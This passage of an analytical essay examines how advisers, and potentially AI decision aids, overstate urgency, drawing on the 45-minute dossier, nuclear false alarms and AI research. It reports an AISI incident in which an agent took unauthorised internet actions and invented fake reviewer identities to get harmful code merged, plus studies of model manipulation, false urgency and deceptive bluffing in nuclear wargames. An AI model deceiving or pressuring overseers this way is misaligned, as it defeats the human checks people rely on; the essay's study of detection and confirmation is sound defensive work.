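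The qualifications disappeared in stages. On 9 September the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, still mentioned the forward storage sites but did not explain what kind of munitions it meant. A week later, a draft of the dossier's main text said the Iraqi military "may be able to" deploy the weapons within 45 minutes. Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's communications director, pointed out that "may" was weaker than the wording in the summary. John Scarlett, the committee's chairman, replied that he had tightened the language, and the published text said "are able to". The foreword left out the storage sites and the military units. The morning after publication, *The Sun*, a popular newspaper, ran the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom" over a story about British bases in Cyprus, and the government did not correct it.

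The 45-minute figure also did not show that an attack was imminent, because it was only an estimate of how quickly Iraq could fire after an order, not evidence that anyone was going to give one.

Brian Jones, who led the defence ministry's intelligence analysts on chemical and biological weapons, objected in writing to the dossier's wording before it was published, but his objections did not reach the prime minister, Tony Blair. Blair told parliament in 2004 that when it voted for war in March 2003 he had not known that the figure referred only to battlefield weapons. His defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, had known, and Blair could have found out by asking at any time in the six months before the vote.

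Four official inquiries examined the claim, and none called it a lie. Lord Hutton found in January 2004 that the government had not used intelligence it knew to be wrong, though he thought the prime minister's wish for a strong dossier might have subconsciously influenced Scarlett and his colleagues. Lord Butler's review that July was more critical. It concluded that the committee should not have used the claim without explaining what it was thought to refer to, and that doing so had raised suspicions that the claim was included because it was eye-catching. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had made a similar criticism in 2003. MI6 later withdrew the intelligence report behind the claim. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that Iraq had posed no imminent threat in March 2003.

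The figure's effect on the decision to go to war is harder to judge. It received enormous attention in September 2002, but ministers had largely stopped using it by the time of the vote. Britain would probably have joined the invasion without it.

### What the cases share

No one has proved that an adviser in any of the five cases invented a deadline he knew to be false. The Mossad estimate comes closest to deliberate exaggeration, but it was about strength rather than time. More often an adviser had good evidence for a narrow claim, such as that the trains would jam or that shells could move quickly to the front, and the leader came away believing a broader one. An adviser's sincerity is therefore a poor test of his advice. Moltke seems to have believed that the army could not turn round, but to judge that claim the Kaiser would have needed to know about the eastern plan that Moltke had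 dropped.

Most of the leaders also had enough time for a useful check. Kennedy had five weeks, Tony Blair had six months, and even Johnson had nine hours on the day of the Tonkin strike. In each of these cases somebody in the government had relevant doubts or knowledge, but that person was on a ship, in a junior post or in an office that nobody had asked. The Tsar and the Kaiser were in a harder position, because the experts they needed were on the staffs that were pressing them. In 1967 the doubters reported to Helms, who could take their findings to the president the same day. That arrangement did not guarantee a correct answer, as the Egyptian plan suggests. The CIA missed a real attack in 1973, a failure that Nakhleh, a senior CIA analyst, attributes partly to the agency's faith in Israeli assessments.

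These five cases are a poor guide to how often urgent advice is wrong, because they are famous for ending badly or nearly doing so. Accurate warnings that leaders act on at once usually lead to no inquiry and few books, and historians hear little about false deadlines that leaders quietly ignored. Most ordinary warnings may have been accurate.

Human advisers also have careers and reputations at stake. Dulles and Bissell both left the CIA within a year of the Bay of Pigs, and Israel's warnings carried less weight after its estimate failed the CIA's check. Such penalties are unreliable, since Scarlett became head of MI6 in 2004, and career concerns can also encourage haste when an officer fears blame for a missed attack more than blame for a false alarm. But leaders know that advisers have these motives and can allow for them. Kent's staff recognised Israel's estimate as a gambit partly because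 they could list what Israel stood to gain. The colonel has no such list for her software, which also faces no career penalty if the eleven-minute figure is wrong.

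## Whether an AI system would come to overstate urgency

Anyone correcting for bias in the colonel's decision aid would have to ask what its developers rewarded and whether it has come to pursue a goal of its own. The rewards could have taught it to use urgent wording habitually, without any plan to deceive. A goal of its own could give it a reason to deliberately understate the time left. The evidence on both possibilities is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments on manipulation, persuasion and simulated crises, and some from a test that went wrong on the open internet.

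### Rewards for approval

Developers often improve a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Suppose the developers of the colonel's software run exercises and give it one point whenever an officer approves its recommendation. This is a natural choice because advice nobody follows is of little use. The software can describe the same fuel trucks as "possible launch, some time today" or as "launch expected within the hour". Suppose also that officers approve 60% of strikes after the calm wording and 80% after the urgent wording.

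In one standard learning rule, each round of training multiplies the weight of each wording by *e* raised to its average score. The odds of the urgent wording therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.8 − 0.6), or about 1.22, per round. If the software starts by using the urgent wording 10% of the time, that share rises to 69% after 15 rounds and 98% after 30. The rule would have favoured longer sentences in the same way if officers had approved those more often.

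A reward for speed would more directly encourage the system to overstate urgency. If developers deducted a fraction of a point from the system's score for every minute an officer spent deciding, a short deadline would raise the score even when it did not change her answer, because an officer who believes she has eleven minutes will not take thirty. Penalizing the time the software takes to produce its options would not have this effect.

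People could get the same result without training anything. A headquarters that tried three versions of the software and kept the one whose advice officers adopted most often would be selecting for whatever made officers say yes.

All of this assumes that urgent wording raises approval, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people commented on phishing emails written by language models. Of the comments that took a clear view of urgency, only 52.4% were favourable. Some readers thought a 48-hour deadline made an email more realistic, while others became suspicious as soon as they noticed pressure. Officers who reacted like the suspicious readers would train the software to sound calm. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's responses to urgent and authoritative messages varied more when the researchers reworded the task. An unreliable effect gives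 some protection against a single fixed message, but less against a training process that tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work.

It does not seem to be publicly known whether developers tune any military decision aid on officers' approvals. They could instead reward accuracy or penalize false deadlines, but to do so they would have to find out which deadlines were false.

### Errors that disappear with the launchers

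If the colonel refuses to strike and no attack comes, everyone learns that the warning was wrong, but if she strikes, nobody can observe whether the launchers would have fired. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A judge who jails a defendant before trial likewise never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

The table continues the example, assuming that an attack is coming within the hour in 30 cases out of 100 and that officers cannot tell which. The developers now give one point for each approval and take one away for each warning they find to be wrong. "Some time today" counts as wrong if the attack was coming within the hour, and "within the hour" counts as wrong if it was not.

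| For every 100 warnings | Calm wording | Urgent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes approved | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong warnings | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong warnings that come to light | 12 | 14 |
| Score if developers count only errors that come to light | 48 | 66 |
| Score if developers count every error | 30 | 10 |

The urgent wording is wrong more than twice as often as the calm wording, but it scores higher because 56 of its 70 errors go undetected when officers approve the strikes. If the developers could see every error, the calm wording would score higher. The problem grows as the urgent wording becomes more persuasive. If officers approved 95% of urgent recommendations, only three or four of the 70 false warnings would be detected.

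Missed attacks are much harder to overlook. If the software reports that there is no hurry and missiles hit the air base an hour later, there will be an inquiry, and the developers will almost certainly change something. Officers would probably also strike less often after a calm message than the table assumes, which would expose more of the software's errors.

Developers could make matters worse by recording every destroyed launcher as an attack prevented. Each false warning that led to a strike would then count as a correct prediction. The software's record would look impressive, which might make the next commander more willing to trust it.

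Exercises avoid much of this problem because their designers decide in advance whether the enemy will attack. Training software only on exercises could allow it to be penalized for every false deadline, whatever the officer did. But designers may prefer scenarios in which the enemy attacks, because false alarms make exercises dull. Outside exercises, captured documents and intercepted messages sometimes reveal what an enemy was planning. They tend to arrive too late to help with training, and they may not settle the question, as the dispute over Egypt's plans in 1967 shows.

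### Urgency as a means to a goal

To deceive a commander deliberately rather than out of habit, the software would need a goal that the commander's refusal could block, enough information about people to predict that they ask fewer questions when a deadline is short, and a tendency to mislead them when that serves the goal. It would also need some control over the time remaining shown on the screen.

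An AI system could come to overstate urgency while pursuing an ordinary military goal. Software instructed to reduce an enemy's missile force might treat the colonel's approval as an obstacle and invent a deadline to get around it, although no commander intended that. A false deadline would also be fairly hard to detect. The first photograph after the strike would reveal a false count of launchers, but it would not show when they were going to fire.

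In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had tried to mislead real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

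In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It needed a human maintainer's approval, so it created fake online identities to press for it, but the maintainer refused. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report, in which one of the invented people claims to have reviewed the code. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to make this comment look independent.

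The agent does not seem to have claimed there was a deadline, and AISI's own account mentions none. WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026) reproduces AISI's published, rewritten version of the invented user's comment, in which the user complains that a crash "affects us daily" and asks for the change to go through. This suggests that waiting does harm, but it sets no time limit. The agent relied mainly on the false endorsement.

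The incident is still important evidence about deception, because nobody had told the agent to deceive. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task. But AISI had set that task, so the agent was using deception as a means and showed no clear sign of having a goal of its own. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

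AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, it may have been unwilling to deceive people it recognised as real. This should reassure a military staff only a little, because decision aids take part in many exercises, and one that mistook a real alert for an exercise could mislead the colonel just as effectively.

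The maintainer's decision could wait, which was an advantage over the colonel. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A believable deadline might have left less time for that vigilance.

### How often a model used false urgency

Google DeepMind has measured how often one of its models, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Most then discussed the topic with the model, while a comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

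In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it only a hidden goal of moving the person towards one answer, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A second language model then searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and false urgency or scarcity.

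Akbulut and colleagues found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when they asked the model to manipulate and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. In separate conversations with simulated people, the rate was 22.3% when the model had only a goal and 1.9% when it was told simply to help the person decide. This suggests that a goal can produce a good deal of manipulation without anyone asking for it. The difference between the last two rates would matter to a developer choosing whether to instruct a decision aid to get strikes approved or to help a commander decide.

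Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to turn people against another group all appeared more often than false urgency, which therefore made up no more than a quarter of the tactics found. Akbulut and colleagues give no separate rate for false urgency in their text, but it appeared in at most 8.8% of replies when the model had only a goal.

Even an exact rate might include replies that were right about the time limit, such as one that correctly mentioned an approaching vote. The researchers defined false urgency as pressing someone to act by emphasising limited time or creating a sense of scarcity, which does not require the time limit to be false. The model that searched the conversations was also only 57% accurate on a set of difficult examples, compared with about 95% on clear ones.

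Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the model or the cards changed sides.

| Subject | Information cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the difference in the share of people who changed sides (46% versus 49%) could easily be due to chance. Health supplements were the only topic on which the instruction clearly increased that share.

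Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their views in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was clearly linked to what people did afterward, such as signing a petition or giving money. The researchers tested only tactics that appeared more than 100 times. They report no significant link for false urgency, which may have been too rare to test.

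These results weaken the case that rewards for approval would favour urgent wording in particular. But a model has little reason to hurry someone's opinion of high-speed rail, whereas time is central to the colonel's decision. A model that seldom mentions deadlines in a political discussion might mention them constantly in a missile alert, and probably should if they are accurate. King (2026), in DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

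A fairly simple experiment could test more directly whether a model would overstate urgency to win approval. Researchers could give it evidence that supports no deadline more precise than "some time today", instruct it either to inform an officer or to win approval for a strike, and compare the deadlines it reports under each instruction. No such experiment appears to have been published.

### Models playing leaders in a nuclear crisis

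Deadlines can affect what a language model recommends as well as what people do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 with a deadline and 9 without. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Payne scored the actions on a scale from complete surrender, which was below zero, to all-out nuclear war at 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450.

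GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its most extreme action was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one deadline game, it wrote that "the existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, in what appears to be the same game, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

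The deadline may not have caused all of this change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. There were also few games, and GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended ones against the other models. The rules may have contributed too, because a model that was losing on the last turn had nothing to gain from restraint, while leaders in a real crisis have to face the consequences.

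The simulation's scenarios supplied the deadlines, so its results do not show that a model would invent one. In one set of games the models often argued that they had to act before an opportunity closed, but they had been told in the scenario that it might not return. Payne also found a lot of deception. When Claude chose actions between 200 and 500 on the scale, 70% of them were more aggressive than it had announced. But it was bluffing an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, which is a different kind of act from misleading a commander it is supposed to advise.

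The results point to another way a false deadline could do harm. A separate program might miscalculate the window and pass a figure of eleven minutes to the language model that drafts the colonel's options. If that model reacted as GPT-5.2 did, it might draft more violent options than it would have with an accurate figure. It might also leave out milder ones, since Payne's scale included eight ways of giving ground and no model chose any of them in 21 games.

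Payne concludes that developers should test models under different time limits, since a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. He also cites a study by Lamparth and others in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and were very sensitive to how researchers described the crisis.

### Persuasion without a deadline

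Software that learned to win approval might not need to overstate urgency. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, analysing 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, each persuader tried to change someone's view of a British political issue. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

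The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12, and their advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

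In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to a real decision, although the stakes were very small.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not study deadlines, and their participants were online volunteers discussing politics or charity. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade. But the results suggest that a decision aid rewarded for approvals might learn to produce a long list of reasons before it learned to shorten a deadline. The two tactics would also work well together. If the colonel's screen showed 37 claims and eleven minutes, she would have about 18 seconds to check each claim.

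Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is reassuring about elections, but it helps the colonel less, because the persuasion only has to last until she gives the order.

### Ordinary error and over-reliance

A sceptic could accept this evidence and still think that deception is the least likely cause of a false deadline. None of these studies tested a military decision aid or the officers who use one. Deception also requires more conditions than an ordinary mistake, which can happen when a tired officer relies on an old image. The system would need a goal, an opportunity and a tendency to mislead people. The earlier experiments on time pressure also found that people accepted bad advice from software that had no goal of persuading them. Ordinary error and over-reliance will probably cause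 more harm than deception for some time, because both are already common.

Wrong time stamps and deliberately shortened deadlines should be compared by which decisions they affect as well as by how often they occur. A wrong time stamp can affect any decision, important or not, while a system pursuing a goal would shorten the deadlines that mattered most to that goal. AISI says the kind of deception in its incident was largely theoretical until recently, so the absence of military cases may not be reassuring for long.

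An AI system seems more likely to overstate urgency out of a habit learned from rewards than through deliberate deception. A plausible mistake in scoring would be enough to produce the habit, and errors in pre-emptive strikes generally stay hidden. The main uncertainty is whether officers approve urgent recommendations more readily, and the studies of phishing and manipulation are inconclusive on this.

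Even unbiased software could produce a series of deadlines that were all too short. Suppose it monitors 100 enemy brigades, none of which will fire for at least six hours, and its estimates are as likely to be too long as too short. If five of the estimates come out at less than an hour, the software will send commanders five false alerts. The other 95 estimates trigger no alert, so nobody looks at them. Investigators who reviewed only the alerts might suspect a habit of underestimating or a deception. They would need to see all 100 estimates to tell that the software had no bias.

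## Testing a claim of urgency against independent evidence

The colonel has eleven minutes to judge a single estimate, so she can't spend weeks examining a hundred of them as investigators can. She needs independent confirmation, which is a check by a source that shares neither data nor methods with the one it checks. The people who watch for nuclear attack have long had to find such a check within minutes, and their false alarms are unusually well documented.

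### Two kinds of sensor

The US warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars to track the missiles in flight. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater for the Senate Armed Services Committee, calls this combination fundamental to the system's design. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A satellite can register sunlight on a cloud as a rocket engine, but radar will find no missile there. If falling space debris shows up on radar as a warhead, the satellites will not have detected a launch.

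The satellites must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up a lot of other things. Duty officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four warnings in that period went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. One involved real missiles, which Soviet forces had fired in training, and the other three were false. No warning had ever reached the final level, a conference that includes the president.

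### American false alarms, 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described picking up the phone at the White House and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

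The operators had reported "high confidence" in the warning. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and it too was following a falling space object. That report was accurate because the object was there, but high confidence in a measurement does not show whether anyone is attacking.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack for testing computers appeared on the live screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses warnings of attack. It showed a mass raid with more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same data appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, but all three command posts were getting it from one source. Within a minute, officers noticed that the data straight from the sensors did not match. The satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles.

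Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told President Carter that officers had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then the warning had already had effects. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. According to a headline on another National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the account Carter received.

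After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure and that he did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Press reports that blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape were a distortion.

Another false alarm came on 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The timings in the table come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

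| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and the count soon jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more that have supposedly already landed |
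| 32 | Officers end the threat assessment conference |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers suspected an error from the start because the sensor displays beside the false figures were blank. Hart and Goldwater report that officers were also suspicious because the figures did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed between command posts. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent out a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens stayed normal, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

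The officers were fortunate that the fault was so easy to spot. If it had sent every command post the same believable report of an attack, the posts would have agreed with one another, and only the blank sensor displays would have revealed the error. A decision aid that drafts a coherent account of an attack would be closer to that hypothetical case than to the actual fault, which produced random twos.

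Strategic Air Command then changed its rules so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from the people who respond to it, whereas the colonel's software does both jobs.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the alarms could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been tenser.

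### Colonel Petrov and the second sensor

Relations were much tenser on 26 September 1983, when an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system was reporting missile launches from the United States, first one and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet radars could give leaders about 15 minutes to respond to an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. During the extra 15 minutes, the satellites were the only source of warning. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation would have lost most of the time the satellites gained. The American launch timeline has the same problem, because radar confirmation arrives while the president is deliberating.

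Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker, judged the alarm false before the ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellites. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the radars showed nothing unusual.

Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Several higher command centres would have assessed the warning, and Soviet forces were organised to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His decision was still brave, because he could not have known how his superiors would react that night.

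Forden and colleagues think that clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite in a position that gave a very different view of the missile fields, so that glare could not mislead both at once. A second satellite of similar design is a good check against glare, but it would be a poor check against a mistake in software that both satellites used.

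An independent check can also answer only part of the question. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had left their silos in the United States, but they did not cover the oceans where Trident submarines patrolled. That may be why Russian officers tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

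### What a confirmation is worth

Independent evidence matters because a decision aid can catch most urgent situations and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a headquarters deals with 1,000 situations, of which 20 are truly urgent. Its aid flags 18 of those 20, along with 20% of the other 980, or 196 false flags. Only 18 of its 214 flags are true, about 8%, because situations that aren't urgent are so much more common.

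The staff now sends every flag to another source before acting. The table compares a source that has its own sensors and methods with one that works from the aid's data. Both confirm 95% of the true flags. The independent source confirms 5% of the false flags, and the one that uses the aid's data confirms 80%.

| | Independent source | Source using the aid's data |
|---|---|---|
| True flags confirmed, of 18 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
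| False flags confirmed, of 196 | 9.8 | 156.8 |
| Share of confirmed flags that are true | 64% | 10% |
| Share of unconfirmed flags that are true | 0.5% | 2% |

The odds that a flag is true start at 18 to 196. A confirmation multiplies those odds by the rate at which the source confirms true flags divided by the rate at which it confirms false ones. This ratio is 19 for the independent source and about 1.2 for the other. A source that agreed with everything the aid flagged would leave the odds unchanged.

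A second AI that is given only the first one's inputs or output therefore adds little. If the staff gave another model the same image of fuel trucks, with the same wrong time stamp, it would probably reach a similar deadline. If it read only the first model's summary, it would have even less basis for disagreeing. It might still catch a subtraction error or point out that one image can't support an exact firing time. But agreement among ten models that had read the same summary would be much weaker evidence than one photograph from a different aircraft.

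With the losses in the earlier calculation, checking first was never worse than striking at once if the chance of a real threat was one third or less. A commander who knew that only 8% of the aid's flags were true would therefore have no reason to strike before checking, however short the deadline.

Evidence that a threat is real does not always show how soon it will arrive. Radar detection of a missile in flight shows both, since physics determines how long the missile will take. A drone photograph of the brigade fuelling its launchers would show that it was preparing to fire, but would not prove the 3:00 estimate. To check that, the colonel's analyst would need something like a record of how long the brigade took between fuelling and launch in past exercises. Someone has to compile such records in advance, as the CIA had done before it appraised Israel's estimate in 1967. Other parts of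 the window are easier to check. With one call, the colonel could ask the cruise missile crew whether it really needs eight minutes to prepare and whether it could start now.

### Keeping score of deadlines

Nobody can tell from a single alert whether a source confirms 5% or 80% of false alarms, or whether a decision aid tends to understate the time left, so a headquarters has to keep a log. The log should record the predicted time of attack, the stated deadline, the evidence available at that moment and the proposed response for every estimate, including those that trigger no alert. It should also keep every revision. If the software moves a predicted attack from 3:00 to 3:30 and then to 4:15, a log with only the latest time omits two failed predictions.

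Predictions are easier to score when they are probabilities. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if an attack comes and 0 if it doesn't. If software forecasts a 90% chance of attack within the hour and no attack comes, its penalty is 0.81, while a 30% forecast would get 0.09. If the evidence supports a probability *q* and the software reports *r*, its expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when *r* equals *q*, so exaggeration worsens the average score, provided that somebody observes the outcomes.

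Software that understated the time left only for strikes people were likely to refuse might still score well on average, because most of its other estimates were accurate. Investigators should therefore check whether it understated the time more often for those proposals than for the rest. To sort the proposals fairly, officers could read them with the deadlines blacked out and mark the ones they would have refused. Counting urgent claims would not be enough, since staffs may propose drastic action more often when an attack really is close.

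If ordinary errors are as likely to be too long as too short, at least 15 of 20 deadlines would be too short by chance only about 2% of the time. With ten deadlines, at least eight would be too short by chance about 5% of the time, so a headquarters that sees few controversial proposals may wait years for a clear answer. Even a strong pattern would be a reason to investigate the software rather than proof that it is deceptive, because the pattern could have an innocent cause. The evidence behind controversial strikes might be thinner, or an engineer might have added a larger safety margin for them.

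When a commander strikes first, investigators cannot use the log to check the predicted time of attack. They can still check the other three inputs to the decision window: how long the crew took to carry out the strike, how quickly the order reached the crew, and how long the software held its data before alerting anyone. To test the predicted time of attack, they can look at cases where commanders refused or delayed a strike. Commanders probably refuse more often when the evidence is weak, so these cases are not a fair sample.

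Exercises and replays fill some of the gap. In a replay, a staff gives the software data from a past case up to a chosen moment and compares its prediction with what happened. Investigators can also change the proposed response while keeping the evidence the same. If the software, given the colonel's data, predicted an attack at 3:00 when the proposed response was a strike, but at 5:00 when the proposed response was moving aircraft off the base, something other than the evidence would be affecting the estimate.

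A language model's training data may include famous crises, so the staff would need to replay obscure or altered ones. A deceptive system might also recognise a replay as a test. Tests can also cause false alarms, as they did at NORAD. The attack that NORAD's system showed in November 1979 was test data, and bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June 1980 because NORAD had rerun the system to reproduce a fault from three days earlier. NORAD officers had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but did not get the money. A separate test centre began operating in September 1980.

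### The true warning of October 1973

A commander who learns that most urgent claims are false may stop believing any of them. After the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. The following June, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Something close to that had happened less than seven years earlier.

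Egypt and Syria surprised Israeli and American intelligence when they attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history written for the CIA, lists six common explanations for the surprise. One is that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had "cried wolf" for two years. He had called 1971 the year of decisions, and it passed without a major one. An Egyptian attack that seemed possible in May 1973 did not come. When troops gathered near the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights that autumn, analysts could reasonably take the buildup for another exercise or another attempt to force Israel into negotiations.

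On 29 September the CIA circulated a report of a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, with all units in position by the end of the month. Richard Kovar, the agency's top Middle East analyst, had to judge whether a Syrian source's war plan was believable, and he and his colleagues answered that such an attack had "no hope of success", according to NHPR's *The CIA And The Hazards Of Middle East Forecasting*. On 4 October an American intelligence report still called major hostilities unlikely in the immediate future.

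Kovar, like Petrov, asked whether the reported attack made sense for the enemy, a test that takes little time and needs no extra sensor. Petrov was right about the Americans, but Kovar was wrong about the Syrians. Penney suggests that Sadat and President Assad of Syria may have been willing to lose militarily if a war restored Arab prestige or made other countries press for a better settlement.

American officials did raise their concerns with another source, Israel, whose intelligence services insisted that there would be no war. Charles Allen, who helped write the report of 4 October, later said that the vigour of the Israeli replies had "a tremendous effect" on the CIA's assessments. The Americans also assumed that Israel would know if anyone was about to attack it. The two governments' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the Americans were relying on Israel and both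 governments believed that the Arab armies would not risk another defeat.

The earlier alarms were only part of the failure, and it is hard to say how large a part. The May alarm was not clearly false, since Penney writes that negotiations had "seemingly averted" an attack. If they did, the analysts had learned the wrong lesson from a correct warning. People keeping a log of predictions could likewise record a correct warning as a false alarm, because an attack that diplomacy prevents looks afterwards like one that nobody had planned.

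The next table uses the illustrative headquarters to estimate the loss from routinely disbelieving claims of urgency. It gives the total loss over the headquarters' 1,000 situations, counting a mistaken strike as a loss of 100 and an unanswered attack as a loss of either 200 or 2,000. It assumes that a strike always stops a real attack and that every check finishes in time.

| Policy | Attack costs 200 | Attack costs 2,000 |
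|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Strike on every flag | 20,000 | 23,600 |
| Strike if a source using the aid's data confirms | 16,260 | 21,480 |
| Strike if an independent source confirms | 1,560 | 6,780 |

At the lower loss per unanswered attack, a commander who ignored the software completely would do far better than one who always obeyed it, which helps explain how disbelief becomes a habit. Once the loss from an unanswered attack is more than about eleven times the loss from a mistaken strike, ignoring every flag becomes worse than striking on every flag. Independent confirmation gives the smallest loss in both columns, but only because the table assumes that it arrives in time. If it came too late for half of the true threats it confirmed, the loss in the right-hand column would rise from 6,780 to 23,880, slightly more than the loss from striking on every flag.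 A commander in that position would need a faster check, or something useful to do while waiting for the slow one.

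## Command practices that keep a deadline from forcing approval

A headquarters can limit a deadline's effect on a decision even when there is too little time to check the deadline. The colonel can't test the 3:00 estimate in eleven minutes, but her superiors can decide in advance what happens if she doesn't answer, what she can do while she waits, and who besides the software keeps track of the time. These rules work the same way whether the deadline is true or false, so they can also slow the response to a real attack.

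### What a signature, a warning or a pause can do

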